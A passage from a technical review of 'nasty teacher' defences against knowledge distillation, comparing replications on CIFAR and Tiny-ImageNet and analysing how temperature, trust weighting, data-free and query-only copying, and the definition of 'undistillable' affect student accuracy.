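Jandial and colleagues' two teachers were about equally harmful on Tiny-ImageNet, which weakens the odd finding that larger teachers are much less harmful there. The opposite finding on CIFAR-100, that larger teachers do more harm, holds up only in part. Every group that made the comparison found that a ResNet-18 student lost more accuracy with a nasty ResNet-50 than with a nasty ResNet-18, but in Yilmaz and Keles's experiments, a ShuffleNetV2 student lost less with the ResNet-50.

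### A student that lost nothing

Every student in these replications ended up below its baseline, with one exception. Jandial and colleagues' plain CNN scored 58.38% on CIFAR-100 when it trained on labels alone, 58.62% with a nasty ResNet-18 as its teacher, and 58.93% with a nasty ResNet-50. The differences are small enough to be chance, so the nasty teachers appear to have made no difference to this student.

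Normal teachers raised the same CNN's accuracy to 62.35% and 61.84%, so the nasty teachers still removed nearly all of the benefit of copying. This counts as a defence under Jandial and colleagues' definition, but it does not meet Ma and colleagues' stricter standard.

The CNN is by far the weakest student tested on CIFAR-100, with a baseline about ten points below MobileNetV2's. It was not among the worst affected, so weak students are not always the most vulnerable.

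The comparison isn't a fair test of that idea, however, because Jandial and colleagues trained the CNN differently. They distilled it at a temperature of 4, compared with 20 for MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2, and used a different optimiser, Adam, with a much lower learning rate. The nasty teachers for CIFAR-100 had been trained with τ_A = 20, so the CNN was distilled at a temperature that their training hadn't targeted. On CIFAR-10, where τ_A matched the distillation temperature of 4, the same kind of CNN with the same optimiser lost 4.04 points.

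Temperature is therefore the most likely reason for the exception. Ye and colleagues also distilled at a temperature of 4 on CIFAR-100. When they used ordinary distillation, as Jandial and colleagues did for the CNN, the students of their nasty teachers, even ShuffleNetV2 and ResNet-18, lost about half a point at most. With one other distillation method, however, ShuffleNetV2 scored only 6.24%, so a low temperature doesn't guarantee a good student. Distilling the CNN again at a temperature of 20 would settle the matter for that network.

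### How reliable are the figures, and how far do they extend?

Ma and colleagues report one accuracy for each combination, without error bars or any mention of repeated runs. Still, it is beyond reasonable doubt that nasty teachers lowered student accuracy under their settings. All 30 students scored below their baselines, whereas some would have scored above them by chance if nasty teachers had no effect. Even the smallest loss, 1.72 points, is much larger than the variation between Kundu and colleagues' seeds on CIFAR-10, which was less than 0.2 points.

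Individual figures are less reliable, especially where the damage is large. On CIFAR-100, Kundu and colleagues' standard deviations reached 0.85 points for a ResNet-50 student and 1.57 for MobileNetV2. These estimates are rough because they come from only two seeds. They may also be too low, because Kundu and colleagues give one accuracy for each nasty teacher, without a deviation, which suggests that they retrained only the students. Results can differ widely when both students and teachers are new, as in the 18-point disagreement over ShuffleNetV2 on Tiny-ImageNet.

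All of these results come from images at most 64 pixels wide, in at most 200 classes. Every teacher and student is a convolutional network, which processes images using small local filters. The students also appear to have started from random weights. In practice, someone copying a model would often start from a network already trained on a large public dataset, which could make the student much less dependent on the teacher's outputs.

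ImageNet is a standard benchmark with about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Ye and colleagues tested only two defences on it, their own CMIM and the "stingy" teacher, which hides all but the highest-scoring classes. With ordinary distillation from a stingy ResNet-34, a ResNet-18 student scored 70.74% and a MobileNetV2 student 71.03%. The baselines for these students, trained with slightly smoothed labels, scored 70.89% and 70.93%.

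The stingy teacher, a defence related to nasty training, did essentially no damage on ImageNet, even to MobileNetV2. This is weak evidence about the effect of scale, because Ye and colleagues distilled at a temperature of 1 on ImageNet, and in their experiments with ordinary distillation the stingy teacher did almost no damage on CIFAR-100 either. Yilmaz and Keles had seen it lower student accuracy on CIFAR-100 by more than 20 points at a temperature of 20. None of the five groups that trained nasty teachers tested them on ImageNet, where they might do better or worse than a stingy teacher.

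None of them used transformers either, the networks behind today's language models and many image classifiers. The closest evidence comes from a different defence. *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (2026) describes a learned matrix that alters a language model's logits so that they carry less of the information a student needs. The experiments used Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models and included a benchmark of mathematics problems. Students became consistently less accurate, even though they trained on the correct answers as well as the altered logits.

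This makes it plausible that misleading logits can harm a transformer as they harm a convolutional network, but it doesn't show that self-undermining training would produce such logits in a language model. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of possible tokens or more at every position in a text. A false peak is harmless in an image classifier when it stays below the correct class, but it could produce a wrong word in a language model that samples its next token from the probabilities. An owner would have to check the quality of the generated text as well as accuracy before concluding that a nasty language model is still useful to its users.

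## How does the damage depend on temperature and on trust in the teacher?

Ma and colleagues varied the student's temperature τ_s and distillation weight α in turn and found that a nasty teacher generally does more harm as either one rises. The weight α sets how far the student trusts the teacher over the labels. A copier chooses both settings, but most of the students in the tables so far trained at the temperature the owner had used, with an α of 0.9.

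### The copier sets the temperature

An owner can't take the choice of temperature away by returning probabilities instead of logits. Raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results has the same effect as dividing the logits by τ. Write the ordinary probabilities as p_k = exp(z_k) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(z_j) over all classes. Then

p_k^(1/τ) = exp(z_k / τ) / Z^(1/τ)

p_k^(1/τ) / Σ_j p_j^(1/τ) = exp(z_k / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

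The factor Z^(1/τ) is the same for every class, so it cancels in the second line and leaves the softmax at temperature τ. Zheng and Yang (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching*, call this a power transform, and *Temperature-Adaptive Transformed Teacher Matching* (2026) restates it. Ye and colleagues point out that a copier who sees only probabilities can use this transform, and could apply a different temperature to each class.

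In the ten-class example, the nasty network's ordinary output for the cat picture is 96.5% "cat" and 1.8% each for "truck" and "frog". The fourth roots of these probabilities are about 0.99 and 0.36. After rescaling, they become 56.1% and 20.6%, the values given earlier for τ = 4.

The copier needs precise probabilities for this. Each suppressed class in the example has a probability of about two in a billion, so a service that rounds to four decimal places would return zero, which stays zero at any temperature. The false peaks would remain after rounding.

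### What happens as the temperature rises

Ma and colleagues distilled students from normal and nasty ResNet-18 teachers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, at temperatures τ_s from 1 to 20. The nasty teachers lowered student accuracy at every temperature, including τ_s = 1, where the student learns from the teacher's ordinary probabilities. The drop generally grew as τ_s rose. The nasty teacher for CIFAR-10 was trained with temperature τ_A = 4, so the student's temperature doesn't have to match the teacher's for the damage to occur.

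Kundu and colleagues ran a similar test on CIFAR-100, with ResNet-50 teachers and a ResNet-18 student, at temperatures of 2, 5, 10, 15 and 20. When the teacher was nasty, ordinary students did worse at every temperature than the "skeptical" students described earlier. When the teacher was normal, ordinary students beat their label-only baseline even at the lower temperatures.

A copier who doesn't know whether the teacher behind a service is nasty can distill at a low temperature, which limits the damage from a nasty teacher and keeps at least some of the benefit of a normal one. For example, the plain CNN that Jandial and colleagues distilled on CIFAR-100 at a temperature of 4 gained from normal teachers and lost nothing to nasty ones.

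That CNN is also an exception to Ma and colleagues' finding that nasty teachers do harm at every temperature. Ye and colleagues' results with ordinary distillation at the same temperature also suggest that the finding has exceptions, though their nasty teachers may have differed from the original ones.

A copier who uses a low temperature as a precaution may lose some accuracy if the teacher turns out to be normal. Frank and Davis (2026), in *A Unified Revisit of Temperature in Classification-Based Knowledge Distillation*, distilled students from normal teachers at nine temperatures between 1 and 40. In their longest runs, accuracy tended to rise up to a temperature of about 10 and changed little after that. At such temperatures the teacher's output is almost uniform, and the lowest-ranked classes differ by less than 0.0001. By shuffling the scores of the lower-ranked classes, Frank and Davis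 found that these tiny differences still helped the students, because the original order carried information about which classes resemble each other.

Nasty training distorts the information that a student learns from the teacher's output probabilities. In long training runs, the settings for temperature and trust in the teacher that help a student most with a normal teacher therefore also expose it most to damage from a nasty one.

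### Why a high temperature does more harm

Temperature changes how heavily the loss penalises different errors by the student. Ma and colleagues attribute the trend to "more noisy logit outputs" at higher temperatures, but temperature adds no randomness to the outputs and never changes the order of the classes.

The cat picture shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a student copies the nasty network's logits exactly, except for one of two errors. The first raises "truck" from 8 to 12, level with "cat", so the student gives the two classes equal probability. The second raises the logits of the seven suppressed classes from −8 to 0, which doesn't change the student's answer. The table shows how much each error adds to τ_s² KL(teacher, student), the teacher's part of the loss before weighting by α.

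| Student's error | τ_s = 1 | τ_s = 4 | τ_s = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "truck" level with "cat" | 0.60 | 1.55 | 1.11 |
| seven suppressed classes too high | 0.00004 | 1.65 | 7.96 |

At a temperature of 1, the harmless error adds almost nothing to the student's loss. At 4, the two errors add about the same amount, and at 20 the harmless one adds seven times as much as the one that spoils the answer. A student that can't match every logit would then reduce its loss most by pushing the suppressed classes down, even if it got the order of "cat" and "truck" wrong. This would hurt small networks in particular. These figures come from invented logits, though, and nobody has measured how real students trade off the two kinds of error.

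Any harm that remains at τ_s = 1 is harder to explain. At this temperature, the two parts of the student's loss combine into a single cross-entropy whose target mixes the teacher's probabilities with the label. Zheng and Yang describe this as label smoothing that adapts to each picture. With the nasty teacher and α = 0.9, the target for the cat picture would be 96.8% "cat" and 1.6% each for "truck" and "frog", which is close to an ordinary label. Any harm more likely comes from pictures on which the teacher is less confident, where the false peaks are large even without softening.

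### Why did one MobileNetV2 score 88% and another 32%?

The published results differ most for a MobileNetV2 student of a nasty ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Compared with its baseline, the student lost 1.99 points in Kundu and colleagues' experiments and 57.85 in Jandial and colleagues'. Both groups trained the nasty teacher with ω = 0.04 and τ_A = 4, and set α to 0.9.

| | Kundu and colleagues | Jandial and colleagues |
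|---|---|---|
| Nasty teacher's accuracy | 94.67% | 94.28% |
| MobileNetV2, labels only | 90.12% | 89.58% |
| MobileNetV2, normal teacher | 91.36% | 89.30% |
| MobileNetV2, nasty teacher | 88.13% | 31.73% |
| Student's temperature τ_s | 4 | 20 |
| Starting learning rate | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Learning rate cut tenfold after epochs | 120, 150, 170 | 80, 120 |
| Total epochs | 180 | 160 |

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two groups' MobileNetV2 results. Kundu and colleagues' figure is an average over two seeds with similar results, and their MobileNetV2 scored 88.76% with a second nasty teacher, a ResNet-50. Jandial and colleagues' MobileNetV2 did badly with all three of the protected teachers they tried on CIFAR-10.

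The likely cause is the student's temperature. Jandial and colleagues' schedule doesn't ruin MobileNetV2 by itself, because the same network reached 89.30% with a normal teacher. Kundu and colleagues' schedule also didn't prevent MobileNetV2 from collapsing on CIFAR-100, where they distilled at a temperature of 20. The comparison isn't clean, because the dataset and the nasty teacher's settings changed along with the temperature. But it fits Ma and colleagues' finding that harm grows with τ_s, and the arithmetic above may explain why.

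The learning rate may have added to the damage. When the student in the earlier example starts to learn from the nasty network, the KL term's gradient on the "truck" logit is about twice as large at a temperature of 20 as at 4. Jandial and colleagues' starting learning rate was also twice as high, so the first steps towards the false peak would have been about four times as large. Large steps can make training unstable, so the high temperature might do less damage with a lower learning rate.

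The length and timing of the schedule could also matter. Frank and Davis found that the best temperature for ordinary distillation depends strongly on the optimiser, the batch size and the number of epochs. With SGD, which both groups used for MobileNetV2, low temperatures did much better in short runs, but high temperatures overtook them in long ones. Larger batches delayed this crossover. But Frank and Davis didn't test nasty teachers, and a difference of 20 epochs seems too small to explain a gap of 56 points.

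Repeating Kundu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 run with τ_s = 20 and everything else unchanged would settle most of this. If MobileNetV2's accuracy collapsed, temperature alone would be enough to cause the failure.

If temperature is the cause, Jandial and colleagues' result is weaker evidence of how well the teacher is protected than it seems. A copier whose student scored 32% would immediately know that something was wrong, and an obvious next step would be to lower the temperature. At τ_s = 4, the copier could expect a student about two points below its baseline, so distillation would bring no gain, but the student would not be useless.

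### Is trusting the teacher less a way out?

A suspicious copier can also lower α. Ma and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 1.0 with a ResNet-18 teacher. The nasty teacher harmed students at every value, but they did better when α was small. Kundu and colleagues tried five values from 0.2 to 0.9 on CIFAR-100, again with a ResNet-50 teaching a ResNet-18, and the student also improved clearly as α fell.

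In the cat example, lowering α changes which errors the loss penalizes most. The label term adds 0.67 to the penalty for making "truck" as probable as "cat", but almost nothing to the penalty for leaving the suppressed classes' probabilities too high. The next table combines both parts of the loss at a temperature of 20.

| Student's error | α = 0.9 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| "truck" level with "cat" | 1.06 | 0.71 |
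| seven suppressed classes too high | 7.16 | 0.80 |

At α = 0.9, the harmless error produces almost seven times as much loss as the harmful one, but at α = 0.1 the two losses are nearly equal. The table also suggests why a nasty teacher can still do harm at α = 0.1. The factor τ_s² multiplies the teacher's part of the loss by 400, and a nasty teacher's widely spread logits make that part large. So even when the teacher's weight is 10%, much of the student's training may go toward matching suppressed classes.

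Ma and colleagues argue that a copier can't avoid the defence by lowering α and still copy effectively. A student with a small α depends less on the teacher, so it also gains less from distillation.

This is a good argument if the copier wants to beat the student baseline, which is the usual reason for distilling when labels are available. At α = 0, the teacher has no influence, so the student only matches its baseline. To do better, the student has to learn something useful from the teacher, and Ma and colleagues found no value of α at which a nasty teacher helped.

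But a copier who has labels need not end up with a worse student than it could train without a teacher. As α approaches zero, the student's loss approaches that of ordinary training on labels, so its accuracy should approach the baseline. The copier can also train one student with α = 0, compare it with the distilled students on images held back from training, and keep the best. Apart from small errors in that comparison, the only loss is then the queries and extra computation used. The drop below the baseline that Ma and colleagues measured applies to a copier who trusts the teacher without making this comparison.

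Neither sweep rules out a gain at some other combination of settings. Both groups varied one setting at a time and appear to have left the other at its default, so the CIFAR-100 runs with a low α probably used a high temperature. A careful copier would lower both. A low temperature gives the suppressed classes little influence, and a low α lets the labels keep the correct class ranked first, so the student might learn whatever useful information remains in the nasty teacher's larger probabilities.

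## Does it still work when the copier lacks training data or labels?

Nearly all the students so far were trained on the teacher's whole training set with correct labels. A copier who has less must depend more on the teacher, which could make a nasty teacher more harmful. But such a copier also gives up less by distilling, because they can't train a model the ordinary way without data or labels.

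### A fraction of the training set

Ma and colleagues trained students on between 10% and 90% of the training images, with either a normal or a nasty ResNet-18 as the teacher and all other settings unchanged. The nasty teacher's students did worse than the normal teacher's at every fraction.

A nasty teacher may do the most harm when the copier has the least data. Jandial and colleagues also varied the amount of training data, comparing ordinary distillation with a higher-temperature version designed to get around nasty teachers. With 10% of the data, the modified version did about 15 points better, a wider gap than with larger fractions.

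Ma and colleagues compare students of the nasty teacher with students of a normal teacher, but not with the same network trained on the same few labels without a teacher. On CIFAR-10, 10% of the data is 500 images per class, and a network trained on so few does much worse than one trained on the full set. So even a distorted teacher might be better than no teacher, and the sweep doesn't establish that a copier with little data should avoid the nasty one.

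### Images without labels

Jandial and colleagues also distilled students on the training images without their labels. The table compares these results with those from their labelled runs, which used a nasty ResNet-18.

| Student | Labels only | Nasty teacher and labels | Nasty teacher, no labels | Modified distillation, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CNN, CIFAR-10 | 86.31% | 82.27% | 82.64% | 87.48% |
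| ShuffleNetV2, CIFAR-100 | 71.43% | 63.67% | 64.41% | 74.17% |

Removing the labels made almost no difference to ordinary distillation, which is unsurprising because they had a weight of only 0.1 in the labelled runs. The result still shows that correct labels at that weight don't noticeably protect a student, and that the harm doesn't come from a conflict between the labels and the soft targets. Ma and colleagues' result at α = 1, where the labels aren't used, supports the same conclusion.

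A copier with no labels could not have trained a classifier without the teacher, so even 82.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is a gain. The results in the last column are worse for the owner, because the modified method used no labels and was still more accurate than training with them.

### Images from somewhere else

These copiers still had the exact pictures the teacher was trained on. An outsider is more likely to have other pictures, which work better the more closely they resemble the originals. In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) copied an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier that was 95.5% accurate. A student reached 93.5% accuracy when they used CIFAR-100 pictures as queries. The best student reached 66.6% with photographs of house numbers and 37.2% with handwritten digits.

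Nobody seems to have repeated this with a nasty teacher. A nasty teacher is trained to make its outputs differ from the reference network's only on the owner's training images, so any distortion on unrelated images is a by-product. Other defences target unrelated images directly. *Isolation and Induction* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2023) trains a model to behave normally on the owner's kind of data and to give uninformative outputs on a separate set of unrelated images, which stand in for a thief's queries.

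### How to distil without any images

A copier with no suitable pictures can manufacture them. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Data-Free Learning of Student Networks*, introduced the method called DAFL. It trains a generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers into an image, and it works as follows:

1. Feed random numbers to the generator to produce a batch of images.
2. Pass the images through the teacher, whose parameters stay fixed.
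3. Score the batch with the generator's loss, and adjust the generator to lower it.
4. Produce a new batch, and train the student to match the teacher's outputs on it.
5. Repeat until training ends, which for CIFAR took 2,000 epochs.

The generator's loss has three parts:

loss = confidence + 0.1 × activation + 5 × balance

The confidence term is the cross-entropy between the teacher's output and its top class, so it is low when the teacher gives one class a high probability. The activation term is the negative of the total size of the features entering the teacher's last layer, because real pictures tend to produce stronger features than noise. The balance term is lowest when the batch covers all classes equally.

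Chen and colleagues tested the three terms on handwritten digits. A student trained on images from an untrained generator reached 88.01% accuracy. Training the generator for confidence alone lowered the student's accuracy to 78.77%, because the images fell into too few classes. Training it for both confidence and balance raised the accuracy to 97.25%, and using all three terms raised it to 98.20%.

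Ma and colleagues used DAFL to distil a ResNet-18 from normal and nasty ResNet-34 teachers:

| Dataset | Normal teacher | Its student | Nasty teacher | Its student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.42% | 92.49% | 94.54% | 86.15% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.97% | 71.06% | 76.12% | 65.67% |

The nasty teachers lowered their students' accuracy by 6.34 and 5.39 points, while their own accuracy fell by less than one point. On CIFAR-10, the student's errors nearly doubled. Ma and colleagues argue that such a drop would be unacceptable in a security-critical application such as autonomous driving. But a copier who started with no data still gets a classifier that is right 86% of the time, which could be good enough for less demanding uses.

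The cause of the harm is less clear. The student's loss in Chen and colleagues' formula contains no temperature, so the student seems to learn from the teacher's ordinary probabilities, in which false peaks are usually small. The generator also favours images that the teacher classifies confidently, which should make the peaks even smaller. Perhaps the harm arises earlier, because the nasty teacher leads the generator to produce worse images. To separate the two causes, one student could be trained on images made with the normal teacher but with the nasty teacher's probabilities as targets, and another on images made with the nasty teacher but with the normal teacher's probabilities as targets.

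Jandial and colleagues also combined DAFL with a nasty teacher on CIFAR-10. ShuffleNetV2 scored 70.04%, MobileNetV2 41.79% and a plain CNN only 16.38%. They give no results for a normal teacher, so the nasty training may not be the cause of these low scores. MobileNetV2 scored higher here than with the full labelled training set at a temperature of 20 (31.73%), so a high temperature may be worse for that network than having no data.

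### What do distorted pictures say about privacy?

Ma and colleagues also tried to reconstruct training data from a nasty teacher, using a method called DeepInversion. Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Dreaming to Distill*, developed it to produce images without a generator. It starts from random noise and a chosen class, such as "dog", and adjusts the pixels step by step until the network sees a dog. Two further terms in the loss keep the image realistic. One penalises noisy or extreme pixels. The other uses batch normalisation, a common type of layer that stores the average and the variance of the signals that passed through it in training:

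feature loss = Σ_l ‖μ_l − m_l‖ + Σ_l ‖σ²_l − v_l‖

Here μ_l and σ²_l are the mean and variance that the new images produce at layer l, and m_l and v_l are the stored values. Yin and colleagues' ResNet-18 student reached 91.43% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when trained on images made with the feature loss, which uses these stored values, and 29.98% when the images were made without it.

Ma and colleagues reconstructed clear pictures of the CIFAR-10 classes from a normal ResNet-34. The pictures they reconstructed from a nasty one contained distorted noise and sometimes features of the wrong class. They conclude that nasty teachers prevent illegal reconstruction of data.

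The pictures don't support so strong a conclusion. DeepInversion produces new images that look typical of a class, and a recognisable dog may not resemble any particular dog in the training set, so a picture's clarity doesn't show whether the training data is protected. Membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a given picture was in the training set, would be a better test. *Efficient Model Stealing Defense with Noise Transition Matrix* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists it among the dangers of a stolen model. Ma and colleagues didn't run such a test. An attacker could also adjust DeepInversion's settings, which Yin and colleagues chose by searching for those that worked best on normal networks.

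How realistic an image looks to people is also a poor predictor of how useful it is for distillation. Yin and colleagues describe DAFL's images as unrecognisable. But the student that Chen and colleagues trained on such images reached 92.22% accuracy on CIFAR-10, slightly higher than the student trained on the realistic DeepInversion images.

### Could an outsider use these methods?

The students in Ma and colleagues' data-free experiments receive only the teacher's probabilities, as the paper says, but making their training images requires more access to the teacher. To improve an image or a generator, DAFL and DeepInversion both need the gradient of the teacher's output with respect to the pixels, and computing that gradient exactly requires the teacher's parameters. DAFL also uses the features before the last layer, and DeepInversion uses the stored batch normalisation values.

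An online service that returns probabilities gives out none of this. The methods suit someone who has the model itself, for instance after extracting it from an app. But that person can run or copy the original network, and would need distillation only to make it smaller or to disguise its origin. The DAFL results are therefore weak evidence of how well nasty teachers work against the black-box copying they are meant to prevent.

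Kundu and colleagues tried to separate these levels of access with a method from Micaelli and Storkey's *Zero-shot Knowledge Transfer via Adversarial Belief Matching* (2019). The method trains a generator to produce images on which the student's and teacher's outputs differ most, measured by KL divergence. For each generator step, the student takes ten training steps to remove the difference. An optional loss term trains the student to match the teacher's attention maps, which show where in an image each block of layers responds most strongly.

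The table gives the CIFAR-10 accuracy of ResNet-18 students, including "skeptical" students, which learn from the teacher through an extra classifier partway up the network. When no labels are available, the final classifier learns from the extra one.

| Teacher | Attention maps | Ordinary student, normal teacher | Ordinary student, nasty teacher | Skeptical student, normal teacher | Skeptical student, nasty teacher |
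|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | yes | 93.41% | 87.70% | 93.52% | 91.76% |
| ResNet-50 | yes | 90.54% | 80.34% | 91.93% | 86.14% |
| ResNet-50 | no | 22.08% | 20.95% | 80.71% | 79.93% |

When the copier could read the attention maps, an ordinary student lost about ten points with the nasty ResNet-50 as its teacher. With the ResNet-34, it lost 5.71 points, close to what Ma and colleagues found using DAFL and the same pair of architectures.

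Without the maps, the ordinary student failed whichever teacher it had, so the score of 20.95% is no evidence that nasty training protects a model. The score also doesn't show that copying without attention maps is impossible, because Micaelli and Storkey lost only about two points on average when they left the maps out. Something else in Kundu and colleagues' set-up, perhaps the larger networks, must have contributed to the failure.

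The skeptical student did learn without the attention maps, the only case where copying worked without them. Nasty training made hardly any difference, as the skeptical students of the two teachers were only 0.78 points apart. The skeptical student's gain of about 59 points over the ordinary student was just as large with the normal teacher, so it mostly reflects a repair to the data-free method, although Kundu and colleagues present it as a sign of how far the student overcomes a nasty teacher.

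Kundu and colleagues call the case without attention maps "black-box". But Micaelli and Storkey's generator still learns from gradients that pass through the teacher, and Kundu and colleagues don't describe a replacement for those gradients. Micaelli and Storkey treat black-box extraction as a separate and harder problem.

### Copying through queries alone

Truong and colleagues showed how a copier can manage without those gradients. If L(x) is the disagreement between teacher and student on an image x, the copier nudges the image by a small amount ε in a random direction u and queries the service again:

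slope in direction u ≈ [L(x + εu) − L(x)] / ε

Combining such estimates from several directions gives a rough gradient for training the generator, but this takes a very large number of queries. On CIFAR-10, Truong and colleagues needed 20 million, or 400 for every picture in the original training set, to reach 92% of the accuracy of the model they copied. More recently, *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) reports a data-free attack that works with fewer queries than the target model had training images.

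Truong and colleagues copied only ordinary models, so the effect of a nasty teacher on this kind of attack is unknown, but their choice of loss suggests it could be severe. The student minimises Σ_k |v_k − z_k|, the sum of the absolute differences between the teacher's logits v and its own logits z. In the ten-class cat example, a student that wrongly raises "truck" from 8 to 12, level with "cat", adds 4 to this loss. One that raises the seven suppressed classes from −8 to 0 adds 56, although its answer is still right. As with distillation at a high temperature, a student with limited capacity would lower its loss more by fitting the suppressed classes first. A copier who suspected this could choose a different loss.

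### What if the copier sees only the top label?

Some services return only the most likely class, so the student is not trained on the false peaks in the teacher's probabilities. Only wrong labels can mislead it, and a nasty teacher produces only slightly more of them than a normal one. A student trained on a nasty teacher's top labels should therefore do about as well as one trained on a normal teacher's.

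A copier can take this route even when the service returns every probability, by keeping only the largest. This amounts to lowering the temperature of the teacher's output towards zero, which moves all the probability onto the top class. But the student has to train at an ordinary temperature, because Yilmaz and Keles's experiments suggest that training on such a target at a temperature of 4 seriously harms the student.

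Nobody appears to have directly tested top-label copying on a nasty teacher. Ma and colleagues, Kundu and colleagues, and Jandial and colleagues all let the student see the full probabilities. The closest evidence concerns an earlier defence that misleadingly alters a model's probabilities but keeps its top label. Guo and colleagues write that this defence "yields to the hard-label stealing", and a nasty teacher also keeps the top label in almost every case. Top-label copying doesn't even require real data. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (2022) presents an attack that uses only predicted labels and trains the copy with the help of a generator. According to Guo and colleagues, this generator is first trained on unrelated images.

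A copier who has pictures but no labels may need only the teacher's top labels. These contain none of the information about similarity between classes that makes distillation attractive, so they are of no use to a rival who already has the true labels. In Jandial and colleagues' label-free runs, the students of the nasty teacher scored 3.67 and 7.02 points below the same networks trained on true labels. The teacher had trained on the same pictures, so its top labels were probably nearly all correct, and a copier who used them alone might have recovered most of the difference. Repeating the two runs with top labels as the targets would be an easy way to test this.

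An owner could return only top labels. Wu and colleagues call this one of the most straightforward defences, but note that it makes the service less useful to honest customers. Adding nasty training to such a service would achieve nothing, because customers would never see the probabilities it distorts.

Guo and colleagues see a limit to every defence of this type. If the copier's pictures are similar enough to those the model was built for, and the copier can make enough queries, theft is generally inevitable, because the model has to give honest users the right answers to the same questions.

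## Does a nasty teacher deserve to be called undistillable, and what does it cost?

The word "undistillable" comes from the title of the paper in which Ma and colleagues introduced nasty teachers. Whether a nasty teacher deserves the label depends on which baseline the copier's student has to beat and which distillation methods the copier may use. Later papers made different choices from the original, and a nasty teacher can pass one test and fail another.

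### What does "undistillable" mean?

Ma and colleagues want a network from which no student of any architecture can learn. Their experiments test only whether a student trained by ordinary distillation from a nasty teacher does worse than the same student trained on labels alone. Jandial and colleagues just require the student to do worse than it would with an unprotected teacher, which is usually easier for the teacher's owner to achieve.

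Yang and Ye (2024), in *Markov Knowledge Distillation*, call a teacher distillable if some method of distillation produces a student that is more accurate than the same network trained alone with label smoothing. Ye and colleagues conclude that an undistillable teacher has to satisfy

accuracy(student distilled by method M) ≤ accuracy(student trained with label smoothing)

for every method M and every student. Yang and Ye also define a weaker property. A teacher is "KD-resistant" to one particular method if that method can't produce a student that beats label smoothing.

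Label smoothing is a small change to ordinary training. The network's target is slightly less than 100% for the true class, with the remainder spread evenly over all classes:

loss = (1 − ε) H(label, p) + ε H(uniform, p)

Here p is the network's output, "uniform" gives every class the same probability, and ε sets the amount of smoothing. With 100 classes and ε = 0.1, the target is 90.1% for the true class and 0.1% for each of the others. This target contains no information about which classes resemble each other, but it discourages overconfidence and often improves accuracy. Yuan and colleagues had argued that much of the benefit of distillation comes from this kind of regularisation. If the baseline already has that benefit, a student has to learn something more from the teacher to beat it.

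Ye and colleagues give two reasons for this baseline. First, label smoothing needs only the labels, so a copier who can't beat it has no reason to query the teacher. Second, distillation turns into label smoothing as the temperature approaches infinity, so a copier should never have to do worse. This limit is exact if the copier softens only the teacher's outputs, which then become uniform. With the loss that Ma and colleagues use, distillation turns into logit matching instead, and a student can do much worse than with label smoothing.

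Yang and Ye's definition is the strictest because it covers every method a copier might use, including those nobody has invented yet. A single successful copy would therefore refute a claim that a teacher is undistillable, but experiments can't prove the claim true. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a formal proof remains an open problem.

The label-smoothing baseline favours the owner, because a student trained with label smoothing is usually more accurate than one trained on plain labels, which makes it harder for a distilled student to beat. Suppose a student scores 77% on labels alone, 78% with a protected teacher and 79% with label smoothing. Under Ma and colleagues' test, the copier has gained from the teacher, but under Yang and Ye's, this attempt at distillation has failed.

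Both of these tests assume that the copier has labels with which to train the baseline.

### How did nasty teachers do in the 2025 benchmark?

Ye and colleagues trained nasty teachers on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet and tried seven distillation methods on each. The table shows student accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. VGG11 is a smaller version of VGG16.

| Dataset | Teacher and student | Label smoothing | Ordinary distillation | Best of seven methods | Gain over label smoothing |
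|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | VGG16, VGG11 | 71.94 | 71.40 | 73.44 | +1.50 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG16, ShuffleNetV2 | 72.65 | 72.44 | 72.83 | +0.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, VGG11 | 71.94 | 72.01 | 72.03 | +0.09 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, ResNet-18 | 78.76 | 78.41 | 79.26 | +0.50 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-34, ResNet-18 | 63.56 | 63.27 | 64.67 | +1.11 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-50, ShuffleNetV2 | 60.61 | 59.57 | 61.55 | +0.94 |

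In all six pairs, at least one method beat label smoothing, so by Yang and Ye's definition none of these nasty teachers was undistillable. Other groups have reached a similar conclusion by changing the student or its training to recover the accuracy lost when distilling from a nasty teacher.

The gains are small, though, and four of the six are below one point. The two smallest are no larger than the variation between runs. For VGG11 with the ResNet-50 teacher, the best method's standard deviation was 0.19 points and its gain only 0.09. Taking the highest of seven test scores also slightly overstates the copier's results, because the highest score is partly luck.

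Only 13 of the 42 combinations of pair and method beat label smoothing. Yang and Ye's own method, Markov distillation, was the only one to do so in all six pairs, by between 0.05 and 1.50 points. Yang and Ye also co-authored the benchmark, so a replication by another group would be useful.

The benchmark partly contradicts Yang and Ye's earlier paper, which reports that nasty teachers resisted the best distillation methods before their own. In the benchmark, a method from 2022 beat label smoothing by 0.50 points with the nasty ResNet-50 and by 1.11 with the ResNet-34. Ordinary distillation also beat label smoothing once, but only by 0.07 points.

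Ye and colleagues tried 13 values of ε, from 0.01 to 0.9, for their label-smoothing baseline, and report that they chose one for which the baseline beat every distilled student. Some students of nasty teachers beat it, so the claim probably refers to students of CMIM, their own defence. Choosing a high baseline makes the result against nasty teachers more convincing, but it also makes it easier for CMIM to qualify as undistillable.

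CMIM's students scored below label smoothing with all seven methods, but often only slightly. The best VGG11 student of a CMIM ResNet-50 scored 71.86%, against 71.94% for label smoothing, while the best student of the nasty ResNet-50 scored 72.03%. The CMIM teacher therefore counts as undistillable and the nasty one as distillable, although their best students differ by only 0.17 points. Ye and colleagues repeated the CMIM comparison with five random seeds, and label smoothing scored higher each time, by 0.09 to 0.27 points. This supports the ranking, but someone copying the model would hardly notice the difference.

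### Would these teachers pass the original test?

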